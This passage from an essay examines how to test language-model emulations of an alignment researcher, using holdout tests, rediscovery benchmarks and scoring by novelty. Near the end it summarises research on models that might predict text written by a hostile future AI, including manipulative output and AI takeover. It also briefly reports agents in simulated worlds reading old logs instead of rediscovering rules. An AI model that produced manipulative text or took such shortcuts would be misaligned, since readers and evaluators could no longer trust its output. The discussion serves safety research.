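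The same fine-tuned model scored 45.7 percent and GPT-5 scored 46.0 percent on 705 pairs from outside language processing, taken from papers published since 2024. The drop may be due to the change of field as well as the change of date. Another tuned version did best on these pairs, at 49.1 percent, but its explanations often became superficial. For example, it might prefer an idea for being "more recent" when neither description had a date. Mule and colleagues did not compare their models with people.

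### Whether an advance will happen

In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) present CUSP, a benchmark that turns 4,760 scientific events from January 2024 to March 2026 into four types of question, covering more than outcomes. The table gives GPT-5.4's scores on events after the model's August 2025 cutoff. It also compares people with GPT-4o on 100 AI research events, with both given the same background material.

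| Question | GPT-5.4 | Random guessing | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will this advance happen? | 49.1% | 50% | 73.0% | 52.5% |
| Which of four approaches will achieve it? | 79.2% | 25% | 67.0% | 40.0% |
| When will it appear? (0 to 1) | 0.27 | Not given | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| Propose an approach (0 to 10) | 5.0 | Not given | Not tested | Not tested |

GPT-5.4's yes-or-no score on events after its cutoff is weak evidence about its ability to predict, because it also scored only about 50 percent on earlier events, when its training data could have included the answers. The questions may partly explain the low scores. Wu and colleagues altered real findings to create questions with the answer "no", and an altered claim may still turn out to be true in someone else's work.

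The proposals are better evidence for the claim in the paper's title. GPT-5.4's proposals scored highest for resembling the approach that succeeded, but received only 3.3 out of 10. For feasibility, the models scored between 4.8 and 6.0. They could propose workable methods, but seldom the one that researchers used. A researcher's record might help predict which workable method they would choose, because that choice depends partly on habit. CUSP does not test this, since it does not give the models any individual's record.

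People did better than GPT-4o on all three types of question they answered. Many of the events had already happened when they answered, although they were told to skip any they recognised. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so the comparison does not show that people would beat GPT-5.4 or newer models such as GPT-6 Astra.

### A model that stops before relativity

A rediscovery test checks whether a model can make a known discovery that was withheld from it. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed the best-known example at a 2026 summit in India. According to The News International's *New AGI benchmark* (2026), he suggested training a system "with a knowledge cut off at 1911" to see whether it could come up with general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915.

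The 1911 cutoff makes the test easier than it sounds. Einstein published the idea that the effects of gravity and acceleration are locally the same in 1907, and developed it further in a 1911 paper. The training data of a model trained on everything up to 1911 would therefore include one of the main premises of general relativity in his own words. The model would still have to work out that gravity is a curvature of space and time. The proposal is close to a temporal holdout test of Einstein, except that the training data also includes a great deal of physics by other people.

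Michael Hla tried something similar with an earlier cutoff. His GPT-1900 has 3.3 billion parameters, and its standard version was trained on about 22 billion tokens of old text. He gave it observations from historical experiments and asked what they implied. In *Machina Mirabilis*, his account of the project, he reports that the model could state that light consists of definite quantities of energy and suggest that gravity and acceleration are locally equivalent. He cautions that it is too small to reason meaningfully.

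Text written after 1900 may have helped the model. Hla, who publishes his models under the name mhla, notes in *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)* that the standard version "includes some post-1900 data". Max Planck proposed the energy quantum in December 1900 and Einstein applied the idea to light in 1905, so even a small amount of later text could contain the answer. Hla built a separate series of models from filtered text to address this, so a reader needs to know which version gave each answer.

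The last stage in training the filtered series is "discovery RL". RL, or reinforcement learning, rewards some of a model's answers over others. If the rewards reflect knowledge of modern physics, whether a person or a program gives them, they can steer the model toward relativity even when its training text contains no modern physics.

It also matters how many wrong answers came with the right ones. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, analyse statements that a model's training data makes plausible but does not settle. If *γ* is the average probability that such a statement is true, weighted by how often the model produces it, then

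expected true statements / expected false statements = *γ* / (1 − *γ*)

With *γ* at 10 percent, the model makes nine false claims for every true one. Someone who knows modern physics can pick out the true claim, but a physicist in 1900 would have had ten claims to investigate. A report on a rediscovery test should therefore give the number of attempts and the share that succeeded, as well as the most impressive answers.

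### How much the prompt gives away

Choosing the decisive experiments for the prompt also reveals part of the answer, because the model no longer has to work out which puzzling results need a new theory. Suppose the physics journals of the 1890s contained 1,000 puzzling results and the tester shows the model the three that later proved important. There are about 166 million ways to choose three results from 1,000 (1000 × 999 × 998 / 6), so the selection alone conveys about 27 bits of information (log₂ of 166 million).

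Physicists at the time did not agree on what the puzzles meant. Asimov Press, in *Designing AI for Disruptive Science*, recounts that many, including Michelson, continued to believe in the ether after the 1887 experiment. Hendrik Lorentz explained the missing signal by proposing that objects moving through the ether shorten in the direction of travel. A prompt that presents the experiment as proof that the ether doesn't exist therefore supplies a conclusion that many physicists at the time did not draw.

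A prompt's description of an experiment may also include findings made after the model's cutoff. Physicists knew before 1900 that light can knock electric charge out of metal, but Philipp Lenard reported only in 1902 that brighter light does not make the ejected electrons faster. A tester who includes that fact in a prompt for a model with a 1900 cutoff gives the model a later discovery that points strongly toward light quanta.

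One remedy is to use a list of puzzles written at the time. In a lecture in 1900, Lord Kelvin described two "clouds" over physics: the failure to detect motion through the ether, and a problem with how energy divides among the motions of molecules. Both turned out to be connected to the coming revolutions in physics. But the lecture is famous largely because Kelvin chose well, so picking it also uses hindsight. It would be fairer to take the puzzles from a random sample of that year's lectures and reviews, and to include puzzles that came to nothing.

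The tester can also let the model request evidence. *The Einstein Test* (Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues, 2026) proposes assessing whether an AI system can independently rediscover known breakthroughs, and its design allows for experiments that would have been possible at the time. This would test the model's choice of experiments as well as its interpretation of the results, though people who know the answer would have to avoid hinting at it in their replies.

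Conditional questions about Ana have the same weakness. She may have measured 40 things in her project on probes and had to work out that only two accuracy figures mattered. If the tester gives the emulation only those two figures, it doesn't have to do that part of the interpretation. The tester should provide the full table of results if she still has it.

### Whether a language model can find new premises

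In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026) argues that language models lack the ability needed for a discovery like general relativity. He works at Google DeepMind, which Hassabis runs. His argument starts from a letter in which Einstein described discovery as a leap from experience to basic assumptions, followed by logical deduction. According to The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might*, Zahavy accepts that a model could probably derive general relativity from Einstein's assumptions but doubts that it could invent those assumptions.

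Zahavy's main reason is that models learn by reducing errors in their predictions, and Newton's theory of gravity left almost no errors to reduce. The known exception was a small shift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had attributed to an unseen planet called Vulcan. He argues that a system that only fits the data would also have added the planet. Einstein instead imagined what a falling person would feel.

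Physicists also had a theoretical reason to doubt Newton. In his theory, gravity acts instantly at any distance, while special relativity allows no influence to travel faster than light. Anyone who knew both theories in 1911 could see the conflict without a new measurement. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) suggests giving a model such consistency requirements along with the old observations. Zahavy's argument leaves open whether a model would respond with a new theory of gravity.

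Current vintage models can't settle whether a model can make such leaps either. GPT-1900 is small, and even the larger talkie loses coherence in long conversations. If a model of this size failed to reach general relativity, it might simply lack ordinary mathematical skill. The tester should first check whether the model can solve problems that physics students of its period could solve. If it can't, its failure to reach general relativity isn't evidence about its ability to make leaps.

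Current models have the skill but already know the theory, so some testers disguise the discovery. *AInstein*, by Mishra, Sahu and colleagues, turns landmark results into puzzles without the original terminology. In *Can LLMs accelerate science?*, Panchekha tested whether ChatGPT Pro would find that planets move in ellipses, as Kepler did. He simulated a solar system and gave the model about 15,000 observations of its sun, its version of Mars and a fixed star, labelled as readings from a "nanocircuit". After 67 minutes, the model had considered Mars circling the sun but never found the elliptical orbits.

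This was one attempt, and Panchekha concedes that he may have made the task too hard by hiding the fact, which Kepler knew, that the readings were positions on a sphere. He also gave the model hints that Kepler lacked, saying that the underlying pattern was extremely simple and almost geometrical. These changes make the task's difficulty hard to compare with that of the historical problem.

Uzunoglu and colleagues note that during their work, frontier models contributed to a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture and to a construction concerning the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. These results are evidence that language models can contribute to discoveries, but people had already stated both problems precisely. In The News International's *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?*, the physicist John Sous expects AI to do extremely well on any well-defined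 problem, however difficult. He thinks interesting physics starts when people meet something confusing and build a model to explain it.

Artificial worlds with invented laws avoid both recall and hindsight, because no one has published the answer. Testers still have to restrict what the agents can access. ARIA (2026), a British research funding agency, found that when old logs were visible, agents in its simulated worlds sometimes looked through previous attempts instead of rediscovering the rules. With the logs hidden, a tester could give Ana and her emulation the same unfamiliar world and compare which experiments each chose to run and which laws each proposed.

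## What a pass says about problems the researcher never faced

People who want to consult an emulation of Ana care mostly about questions she hasn't answered yet. If the emulation passes a temporal holdout test, they might argue as follows:

1. The emulation predicted Ana's later work better than the baselines did.
2. Some of that work concerned problems that were new to her.
3. So the emulation will reason as she would about new alignment problems.

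The third statement doesn't follow from the first two, because the emulation may have predicted only her work on familiar problems. Even if it also predicted her work on unfamiliar ones, the alignment problems of 2030 could be much further from her record than anything she worked on in 2025.

The researcher's later papers are still the best source of evidence, because only they independently record what she did with new problems over months of work. Questions about her old papers can't test how she handles something new, and her answers to invented questions would be quick opinions.

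### How much of the later work is new

Most of a researcher's later work continues their earlier work. Among the physicists Zeng and colleagues studied, typically about one in five papers broke with the physicist's earlier ones. If the same is true of Ana, about four of her 20 targets concern something new to her. An emulation could lose all four, win half of the other 16, and still pass with 8 out of 20.

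*The Alien Space of Science* reports a real forecast with this pattern, though for a whole field instead of one person. It reduces papers about language models to combinations of 191 recurring ideas, such as a training technique or a way of evaluating models. The team trained a small model, using only papers from before 2025, to judge which ideas fit together. They then ranked all 1,143,135 possible sets of three ideas and compared the top 10,000 with the sets that appeared in 2025 papers.

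| Sets of three ideas in 2025 papers | Number | Found in the top 10,000 | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had appeared together before | 1,013 | 733 (72%) | 9 |
| Had never appeared together | 1,411 | 29 (2%) | 12 |
| All | 2,424 | 762 (31%) | 21 |

Overall, the forecast did 36 times as well as chance. On the new combinations, it did 2.4 times as well as chance and missed 98 percent of them. When the team favoured combinations that few existing authors seemed likely to think of, the team found 40 new ones, but the total fell from 762 to 453. A developer who chooses between versions of an emulation by average score may therefore pick one that is worse on new problems.

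The team also tested individual authors by giving a model part of an author's work and having it match the author to a withheld 2025 paper that shared no ideas with that part. The AUC was about 0.55 to 0.56, barely better than guessing. Some of these authors had only two papers in the collection, so a longer record might do better. Still, the result suggests that a person's record may reveal little about their next paper when the two share no ideas.

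### What the researcher learns after the cutoff

By the end of 2025, Ana has had two more years of failed experiments and arguments with colleagues, while the emulation has only her record up to 2023. *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, a LessWrong post, argues that better imitation won't close this gap. Learning changes a person's brain, while a language model's weights normally stay fixed during use. A longer prompt can supply new information but, the post argues, probably not the new ways of thinking that people develop over years in a field.

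The post's example is a model that watches a program learn the video game Breakout over a million steps. The program improves by changing its own weights. The model's weights are fixed after training, so it can't reproduce the effects of further changes to the program's weights. The post accepts that a language model can imitate a person today, or the same person after a month of studying an introductory subject, but argues that it can't imitate learning well enough to follow someone who spends years building a new field.

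One reader suggested letting a model learn something in its prompt and then training its weights on the result. The post's author replied that this might work, but the learning would come from the added training procedure, not from imitation. Anyone who adds such a procedure to Ana's emulation needs a new test, because the old one covered a system that did not change.

Forecasts by language models get worse with time. *Mind the Gap* (2021) reports that models performed up to 16 percent worse on articles published up to two years after their training period, and that the loss kept growing. Dong and colleagues trained forecasting methods on citation links up to 2014 and tested them on links that appeared one to six years later. Most did worse as the gap widened. *ForeCite* (2025) predicts how often a paper will be cited. Its smallest model held its accuracy for up to a month past the cutoff,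 and two years later it was still better than many earlier methods.

These studies give a reason to check the dates of an emulation's successes, since success on papers from early 2024 is weak evidence about how it would do on papers from late 2025. None of the studies measures how well a model reproduces one person's reasoning.

A tester can check whether missing experience explains a decline by adding Ana's 2024 work to the record and repeating the test on the 2025 targets. If the emulation improves, regular updates to its record may be enough to keep it useful. If it doesn't, either the record lacks something she learned but never wrote down, or the model can't use what the record contains.

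### Whether a failure says more than a pass

An emulation that reasons as Ana does on new problems should also do so on familiar ones, so failing on the familiar ones is evidence against both. Passing doesn't work the same way in reverse. Suppose that, before the test, someone considers three possibilities equally likely. The emulation is faithful on all problems, only on familiar ones, or on none. Suppose also that familiar problems decide the result. In Ana's 20-target test, an emulation with a true win rate of 40 percent passes about 65 percent of the time, and one that guesses passes about 4 percent of the time. After a pass, the probability that the emulation is faithful on all problems is

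0.65 / (0.65 + 0.65 + 0.04) ≈ 0.49

and after a failure it is

0.35 / (0.35 + 0.35 + 0.96) ≈ 0.21

The probability started at 33 percent, so the small test moves it by a similar amount in either direction. A very large test, which never makes a mistake, would move it to 50 percent after a pass and to zero after a failure. Adding more targets of the same kind therefore makes a failure much more informative but a pass hardly more so, because both kinds of partly faithful emulation still pass.

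A failure counts against the emulation only if success was possible. Suppose Ana's laboratory unexpectedly closes in 2025 and she takes a job in robot safety. The tester can tell the emulation and the baselines about the closure and the new job, then ask again what she will work on and what she will conclude. If the emulation now does well, the first failure was due to an unpredictable event. If it still does badly on questions that Ana answers consistently, the failure counts against it.

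### Scoring by novelty and time

The best available repair is to score new problems separately:

1. Before scoring, rank the targets by how far each one is from everything in the record.
2. Divide the ranking into four equal groups, and note how long after the cutoff each target's content first appeared.
3. Calculate the person-specific gain in each group.
4. Check whether the gain falls as distance or time increases.

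A target's distance from the record should depend on the question Ana took up, not her conclusion. Otherwise every target on which she changed her mind will count as distant, and the emulation will seem to fail on new problems when it has only failed to predict a change of mind. Embeddings are an easy way to measure distance, but they respond to vocabulary, so they may rate a familiar argument as distant because it is about robots, or a new one as close because it is about probes. Two colleagues who don't know the scores can correct the ranking by judging whether each problem called for reasoning that the record doesn't contain.

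It also helps to measure how far each target is from the field's literature. Robot safety may be new to Ana but familiar to others, so the underlying model's training data may cover it extensively. A problem that is new to everyone better represents the problems people hope to give the emulation.

The following invented results come from emulations of 50 researchers with 20 targets each, which gives 250 targets per group.

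| Distance from the record | Emulation matches the researcher | Field-only baseline matches | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest quarter | 70% | 45% | 25 points |
| Second quarter | 58% | 42% | 16 points |
| Third quarter | 46% | 39% | 7 points |
| Newest quarter | 34% | 34% | 0 points |
| All targets | 52% | 40% | 12 points |

The average gain has a standard error of about 3 points if exactly one of the two forecasts is right on 30 percent of the targets and targets cluster by project, as in Ana's test. The emulations pass easily, but on the newest quarter a general model with no record of the researcher does as well as they do. The standard error there is about 5.5 points, so the true gain could be as high as 11 points, but the drop of 25 points from the nearest quarter is unlikely to be due to chance.

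Ana's 20 targets alone are too few to produce such a curve. Suppose her emulation loses on all five of her newest targets. An emulation that wins 40 percent of the time at every distance would still lose all five in about 8 percent of tests (0.6⁵), and more often if the five came from the same project.

Later papers also tend to be further from the record, so the tester has to separate the effects of distance and time. The tester can compare near and distant targets from the same months, and early and late targets at about the same distance. A gain that falls with distance even in the first months suggests the emulation can't extend her reasoning. If the gain falls only with time, she has probably learned things the emulation lacks.

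The researcher may also be less consistent on new problems, because people's views on them are often unsettled, so the tester needs a separate ceiling for each group of problems.

*Hakken* (2026) describes a system that predicts scientific discoveries. The paper scores the predictions in separate periods after the cutoff, counting how many later discoveries the system predicted and how many it missed. It doesn't treat an unfulfilled prediction as a definite error, because someone may make or publish the discovery later. Likewise, a project that an emulation predicts for Ana in 2024 may not appear until 2026. A tester can leave such a forecast open, provided the emulation had only a few attempts.

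### Beyond the most distant paper

Suppose the results had been better, with a gain of 12 points in all four groups. They still wouldn't show whether the gain continues on problems further away than any of the targets. It could stay the same or fall sharply just past the last paper. Future alignment problems may involve AI systems that work alone for months or recognise when people are testing them, but the record contains only Ana's thoughts about chatbots.

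Statistical theory allows conclusions about new cases when they come from the same distribution as the tested ones, meaning that the same process produces both with the same frequencies. Without that condition, the conclusion depends on an extra assumption. Let *w* be the share of future problems that resemble the tested ones, and *a* the emulation's match rate on those. On the rest it has an unknown match rate *b*, so

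overall match rate = *wa* + (1 − *w*)*b*

If the model's success rate is 52 percent on problems like the tested ones, and three-quarters of future problems are like those, its overall rate can be anywhere from 39 to 64 percent, depending on how it does on the rest. If only a quarter of future problems are like the tested ones, the range is 13 to 88 percent. Testing more targets gives a better estimate of the first success rate, but leaves unknown both the model's success rate on other problems and how common those problems will be.

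*Imitative Generalisation (AKA 'Learning the Prior')* proposes a way to avoid this kind of problem when training AI systems. The method would use machine learning only where training and test cases come from the same distribution, and people would supervise how the system applies its knowledge elsewhere. The paper presents the method as a research proposal with serious open questions.

The same principle suggests a check for emulations. If the emulation has answered 100 new problems, Ana can answer ten of them, chosen at random, without seeing its answers. The sample then comes from the problems for which people want to rely on the emulation. If all ten answers match, the emulation's match rate on that batch is probably at least 74 percent, because an emulation with a lower rate would match all ten less than 5 percent of the time. A reader commenting on *What if we just simulate a bunch of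 alignment researchers*, a post by the alignment researcher johnswentworth, similarly proposed that an AI system imitating a researcher could occasionally query the real one.

These spot checks work for questions that Ana can answer in an afternoon. If a problem would take her three years, checking the emulation's answer this way would also take three years, and the emulation was meant to save that time.

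### Reasoning in unfamiliar physics

A diagnostic from July 2026 gives some idea of how language models behave when a problem departs from what they know. Zhang (2026), in *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, gave three models descriptions of worlds whose physics differs from ours. Each trial had four stages:

1. The model reads 10 to 12 observations in everyday language and works out rules that explain them.
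2. It restates its rules precisely enough for someone else to apply.
3. It uses them to predict what happens in new situations.
4. It reviews its earlier answers for mistakes.

Each stage ran in a fresh session that carried over only the model's final text from earlier stages. To pass, a model had to succeed at the first three stages and get every prediction right. In the first two worlds, its set of rules also had to be well organised.

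| World | Main rule | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *F* = *mv* | A push sets an object's speed, not its acceleration | 3/5 | 2/5 | 1/5 | 6/15 |
| Aristotle's mechanics | Heavier things fall faster, and motion stops when the push stops | 2/5 | 4/5 | 0/5 | 6/15 |
| Decay World | Every measurable quantity shrinks by 1 percent per second | 0/5 | 0/5 | 0/5 | 0/15 |

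In many of the failures, the models reverted to ordinary physics. In the *F* = *mv* world, Gemini used Newton's law in four of its five trials, although the observations contradicted it. In Decay World, the models made 60 numerical predictions and always got the direction of change right, but 23 of the numbers were wrong. The typical mistake was to assume that energy was the quantity that decayed. In ordinary physics, the energy of a weight on a spring depends on the square of how far it swings, so if the energy fell by 1 percent per second, the swing would shrink by only half a percent. In Decay World, the swing shrinks by 1 percent.

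The pass rule makes the models look worse than their individual answers do. In the first world, GPT-5.5 failed three trials only because its rules were badly organised; its predictions were correct. In Decay World, a model that got each number right 62 percent of the time would get all four in a trial right only about 15 percent of the time, and it would still have to meet the other requirements. Five trials per model in each world are also too few to rank the models reliably, and newer models may do better.

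Zhang's results are evidence about the kind of model people use to build emulations, not about any emulation's fidelity, because the models had no researcher's record and imitated nobody. An emulation of Ana might similarly respond to an unfamiliar problem with the field's usual answer in her vocabulary. In a table of gains by distance, the gain would then shrink toward zero as distance grows. The comparison is imperfect because Zhang's worlds contradict physics the models have learned well, while a new alignment problem may have no precedent.

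The models were also bad at noticing their own mistakes. Among trials with an error in the first three stages, the model's review reported no error in 5 of 6 trials in the first world, 7 of 9 in the second and 10 of 15 in the third. An emulation's assurance that it understands a new problem is therefore weak evidence that it does.

The LLM judges also had trouble. When the two judges disagreed about Aristotle's mechanics, a human audit sided with the GPT judge in 14 of 17 cases, but for the *F* = *mv* world it sided with the Claude judge in 10 of 12. A judge that works well on Ana's familiar papers may therefore be unreliable on the newest ones, so colleagues should check its decisions in that quarter separately.

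### When the model predicts an AI's work

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) examines what could happen if people asked a language model for alignment research from the future, such as the Alignment Forum's posts from 2050. It treats the model as a predictor of whatever text would appear under the stated conditions. Asking for Ana's work from 2030 is similar.

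The model might not predict the future at all. Its training data was all written before its cutoff, so the most likely source of a page dated 2050 is someone pretending to write in 2050. Hubinger and colleagues found some signs of this in GPT-3.5. The model tended to use "today" for the present even when they told it to write from a future date, and it often judged newspaper excerpts dated after 2022 to be fake. The evidence was inconsistent, since the model could reject an article dated 2050 and accept the same article dated 2100.

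One suggestion is to train a model on text in date order or to label every document with its date and web address. Even with text in date order, the model would mostly practise predicting a short way ahead. A holdout test can measure whether this practice helps it predict two years ahead, but not whether it helps it predict twenty years ahead.

A more dangerous possibility is that the model does predict the future and predicts that an AI system wrote the text. Hubinger and colleagues compare this to chess. An extremely strong game from 1990 almost certainly had human players, while one from 2022 almost certainly had a computer player. GPT-3.5 once ended an article it wrote about the future of AI by naming "an AI writer" as the author.

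The better the work that someone requests, the more likely this becomes. In an invented case, a model thinks there is a 10 percent chance that an AI system will write the posts under Ana's name in 2030. It gives Ana a 1 in 100,000 chance of solving alignment in a post, and the AI system a 1 in 1,000 chance of posting what looks like a solution. For a post that claims to solve alignment, the probability of an AI author is then

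(0.1 × 0.001) / (0.1 × 0.001 + 0.9 × 0.00001) ≈ 0.92

If the model rates that system as likely to be hostile, it will predict a text meant to manipulate readers. Hubinger and colleagues argue that such a prediction could be dangerous even if the model is no more capable than a person.

A pass on Ana's papers from 2024 and 2025 gives almost no evidence against this risk. Those papers are about as good as her earlier ones, so nothing in them would lead a model to attribute them to a superhuman author. The risk begins when someone asks the model for work that she probably couldn't produce, and a holdout test contains no such work.

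One remedy Hubinger and colleagues discuss is to train only on old text and predict no further than the present, as a holdout test does. This lowers the chance that the model predicts what a powerful AI would write, but it leaves less text for training and rules out predictions about the future. Another remedy is to ask only for work that a person could plausibly have done. Conditional questions about one problem at a time fit that limit better than a request for a finished theory.

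In his post, johnswentworth describes a similar dilemma. A model has to go far beyond his existing work to write a useful post of his from 2050. But if it predicts the world of 2050 too well, it may predict that AI has taken over and write what that AI would publish under his name. He points out that nobody knows how large the gap is between going far enough and predicting too well, and he considers near dates safer than distant ones. Simulating researchers in a protected environment would avoid the problem, but he argues that a prompt alone can't create such a simulation.

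He still defends imitation as a last resort. If very capable AI were about to arrive and no better plan existed, he would ask a model for alignment research from the near future and read it before asking for more.

### Matching the researcher and being right

The simplest argument for imitation in that post is that it would do no worse than the researchers themselves. Even where it holds, this promises only answers as good as theirs. Suppose that Ana is right on 60 percent of yes-or-no questions about a new kind of AI system, and her emulation agrees with her on 80 percent. The emulation's own accuracy could be anywhere from 40 to 80 percent, depending on whether it departs from her when she is right or when she is wrong. If its departures have nothing to do with which of the two she is, its accuracy is

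0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.56

Running a hundred copies of the model doesn't solve this, because they share most of the researcher's mistakes. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among a hundred independent researchers.

When a benchmark can measure correctness, how closely a model matches a particular researcher may matter little. In its August 2026 work on ten known alignment failures, Anthropic reports that the best methods from its automated researchers beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. Starting the automated researchers with human ideas did not improve the results. Anthropic limits its conclusion to "well-characterized failures".

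Success on a benchmark doesn't carry over reliably to new tasks. In the earlier project with nine copies of Claude, Anthropic applied the best method for chat tasks to mathematics and coding. The method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, where 1 means doing as well as a model trained on correct answers.

When a problem has no benchmark, people can't easily tell whether an answer from Ana or her emulation is right. *Can we safely automate alignment research* suggests that automated empirical research could help test and improve ways of evaluating AI systems' outputs and the process behind them. Until such methods exist for these problems, people's trust in the emulation depends on how much they trust Ana.

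Her judgement on new problems needs its own test. The tester can collect the claims she made about unfamiliar problems in 2018 or 2020, rank them by distance from her work at the time, and ask experts which have held up. If she was usually right about probes but usually wrong about unfamiliar problems, an emulation that matched her perfectly would usually be wrong about those problems too.
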